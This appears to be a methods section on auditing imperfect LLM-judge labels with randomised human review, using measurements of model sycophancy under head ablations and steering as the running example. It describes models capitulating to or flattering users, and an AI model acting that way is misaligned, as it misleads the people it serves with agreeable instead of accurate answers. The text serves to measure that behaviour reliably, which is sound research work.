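A simple random audit may include few long or strange replies, where judges tend to make more mistakes. Design-based supervised learning lets a researcher read more of these, as long as every reply has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for social scientists who label documents with a language model and then run a regression on the labels. In their simulated example, 90% of the labels were correct, but without correction the regression's nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 40% of the time.

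The method has three steps. The researcher uses the audited replies to train a model that predicts the human label from the judge's label and other features, such as length and arm. Each reply's prediction comes from a model that did not train on that reply. The researcher then builds a corrected label for every reply,

$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat g_i),$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the prediction, $\pi_i$ is the chance that people would read the reply, and $R_i$ is 1 if they did. Finally, these corrected labels replace the true ones in the analysis.

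A corrected label can fall far outside the range 0 to 1 and still be right on average. Suppose a reply is sycophantic, so its true label is 1, and it has a predicted label of 0.2 and a 10% chance of being selected for a person to read. Its corrected label is 0.2 if it isn't selected and 0.2 + 0.8/0.1 = 8.2 if it is. The average over the random selection is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 1, the true label. A poor prediction therefore doesn't bias the result, because its errors cancel in the same way as a judge's do in prediction-powered inference.

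In an ablation study, people could read half of the replies over 250 words and a tenth of the rest. The study would then regress the corrected labels on the arm, the type of prompt and their interaction. Replies have to be selected with the planned probabilities. If annotators skip replies that look tedious, the true probabilities are unknown and the guarantee no longer holds. Very small probabilities also cause trouble, even when known, because a single reply with a weight of 500 can dominate an arm.

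### When the human labels are wrong too

These methods recover the rate the annotators would have reported if they had read everything. If annotators find 95% of cases and wrongly flag 5% of non-cases in both arms, a true fall of 30 points appears as 27 points even if the judge's errors are perfectly corrected. If the annotators' error rates differ between arms, the corrected result contains a false effect, as it would with a faulty judge.

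In many audits, two people label each reply and an expert settles only some of the labels. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the correction twice to make use of all these labels. They first predict the expert's label $A_i$ from the two annotators' labels, the judge's score and other features. Writing $\hat\mu_i$ for that prediction, $V_i$ for whether the expert reviewed the reply and $r_i$ for the known chance of a review, they compute

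$$M_i = \hat\mu_i + \frac{V_i}{r_i}\,(A_i - \hat\mu_i).$$

They then use $M_i$ in place of the human label $y_i$ in the formula of Egami and colleagues.

The expert must also review some replies on which the two annotators agreed, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss errors that both annotators made. Suppose the annotators agree on 170 of 200 replies, and the expert reads a random 34 of the 170 and overturns 2. Each of the 34 represents five replies, so about 10 of the 170 agreed labels are probably wrong.

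Chew and Williams report that, when the annotators' labels contained useful information, their method reduced the typical error of an estimate by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. One of their two tests was fully simulated. The other used real Wikipedia comments and crowdworkers' labels, with a reference panel's judgments treated as the truth. The method assumes that the expert applies the definition correctly, so it can't correct errors caused by a rubric that defines sycophancy badly.

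### Several judges and no human labels

It is possible to estimate error rates without any human labels if at least three judges label the same replies. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the true rate and each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. If the judges make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, the covariance between the labels of judges $i$ and $j$ is

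$$\text{Cov}(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) = p(1-p)J_iJ_j,$$

and the full set of frequencies determines all seven unknowns, as long as the judges are better than chance.

Errors that judges share break this assumption and make the judges look more accurate than they are. In the earlier panel, every judge was wrong on the same 10% of replies and had an overall error rate of 20%. Any two of these judges agree on 82% of replies. From that agreement, a researcher who assumes independent errors and a behaviour that occurs half the time would estimate an error rate of just under 10%, about half the true figure.

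The problem is worse if an intervention changes how many errors the judges share. Suppose an ablation leaves true sycophancy at 60% but makes a fifth of the sycophantic replies so subtle that every judge labels them as ordinary. The calculation would put sycophancy at 48%, a false drop of 12 points. The label frequencies would fit the statistical model perfectly, because three independent judges would produce the same frequencies if the true rate were 48%. Adding more judges who miss the same replies would not reveal the error. Given how much the 32 judges' errors overlapped in Li, Yu and Li's study, such estimates can help plan an audit but are a poor replacement for one.

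### Conversations that the judge can end

So far each reply has had a single label that couldn't affect any other reply. In a test of sycophancy over several turns, a script may keep objecting until the judge decides that the model has given in, so the judge's mistakes affect which replies the model produces. If a model never gives in and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its replies, a script with up to five objections will record the model as giving in in 23% of conversations.

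The error rate may also depend on earlier turns in the conversation. A judge might wrongly flag 2% of firm replies in general, but 15% once the model has apologised. If an ablation makes the model apologise sooner, the judge will be less reliable for more of its conversations. A single pair of error rates per arm can't describe this, and auditing only the recorded turns would miss those that would have followed a false stop.

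A randomised audit can avoid both problems if it treats the whole conversation as the unit. Before the experiment starts, the researcher randomly selects some conversations in each arm with a known probability. In those conversations, the script ignores the judge's stop signal and delivers every objection, and people then label whether the model ever gave in. The judge's verdict is still the one the normal stopping rule would have produced, so it is comparable with the verdicts for unaudited conversations. The corrections above then apply to conversations instead of replies.

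Randomly selecting individual turns would be far less efficient if the outcome depended on all of them. If each turn in a five-turn conversation had a 20% chance of being read, people would read only about 1 in 3,000 conversations in full.

This design follows from the reasoning about known selection probabilities, but the papers did not test it. Fiedler's analysis does not cover adaptive data collection, and Yiqun Chen and colleagues list repeated measurements over time as an unsolved problem.

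### The direction has to be computed again

A corrected outcome rate is a valid estimate of what ablating a particular set of heads does, even if the researcher chose those heads using wrong labels. It doesn't show that they were the right heads to choose. Similarly, if the judge favoured long replies when it labelled the training examples for a steering direction, that direction will still include length, however carefully people audit the final outputs.

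The simplest repair is to have people label the examples behind the direction and compute it again. This is often feasible, as Aamir and Bin Adil's capitulation directions came from 355 cases for one model and 313 for the other. For larger sets, the corrected labels $\tilde y_i$ can serve as weights in the two averages,

$$\tilde v = \frac{\sum_i \tilde y_i h_i}{\sum_i \tilde y_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-\tilde y_i)\,h_i}{\sum_i (1-\tilde y_i)},$$

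where $h_i$ is the activation on reply $i$. With a random audit, this removes on average even a bias that depends on length, because the audit corrects each coordinate of the activations as well as the overall count. The proofs by Chew and Williams cover averages of this kind, but their experiments concern text classification and not model activations.

Noise limits how well a small audit can correct a direction, because a direction can have thousands of coordinates, while a rate is one number. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, a direction computed from 200 correctly labelled replies in each group had a cosine of 0.89 with the true direction. With 50 in each group, it would be 0.71. If the judge is usually right, the corrected labels would give a better direction than those 100 human labels alone, but a few replies with large weights could pull it toward their own topics.

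A study that selected heads should rescore every candidate, including those it rejected. The formula above doesn't directly correct a head's AUROC, because AUROC depends on pairs of labels. The easiest method is to compute it from the human-labelled replies alone. If the top heads change substantially, the original selection depended on the judge's mistakes.

The new direction or head set then needs a test on new prompts. The audited replies from the first round were used to choose it, so testing it on them would make it look better than it is. The judge's old error rates don't apply either, because a different intervention produces different text. The researcher has to generate new replies in every arm and have people label a new random sample of them.
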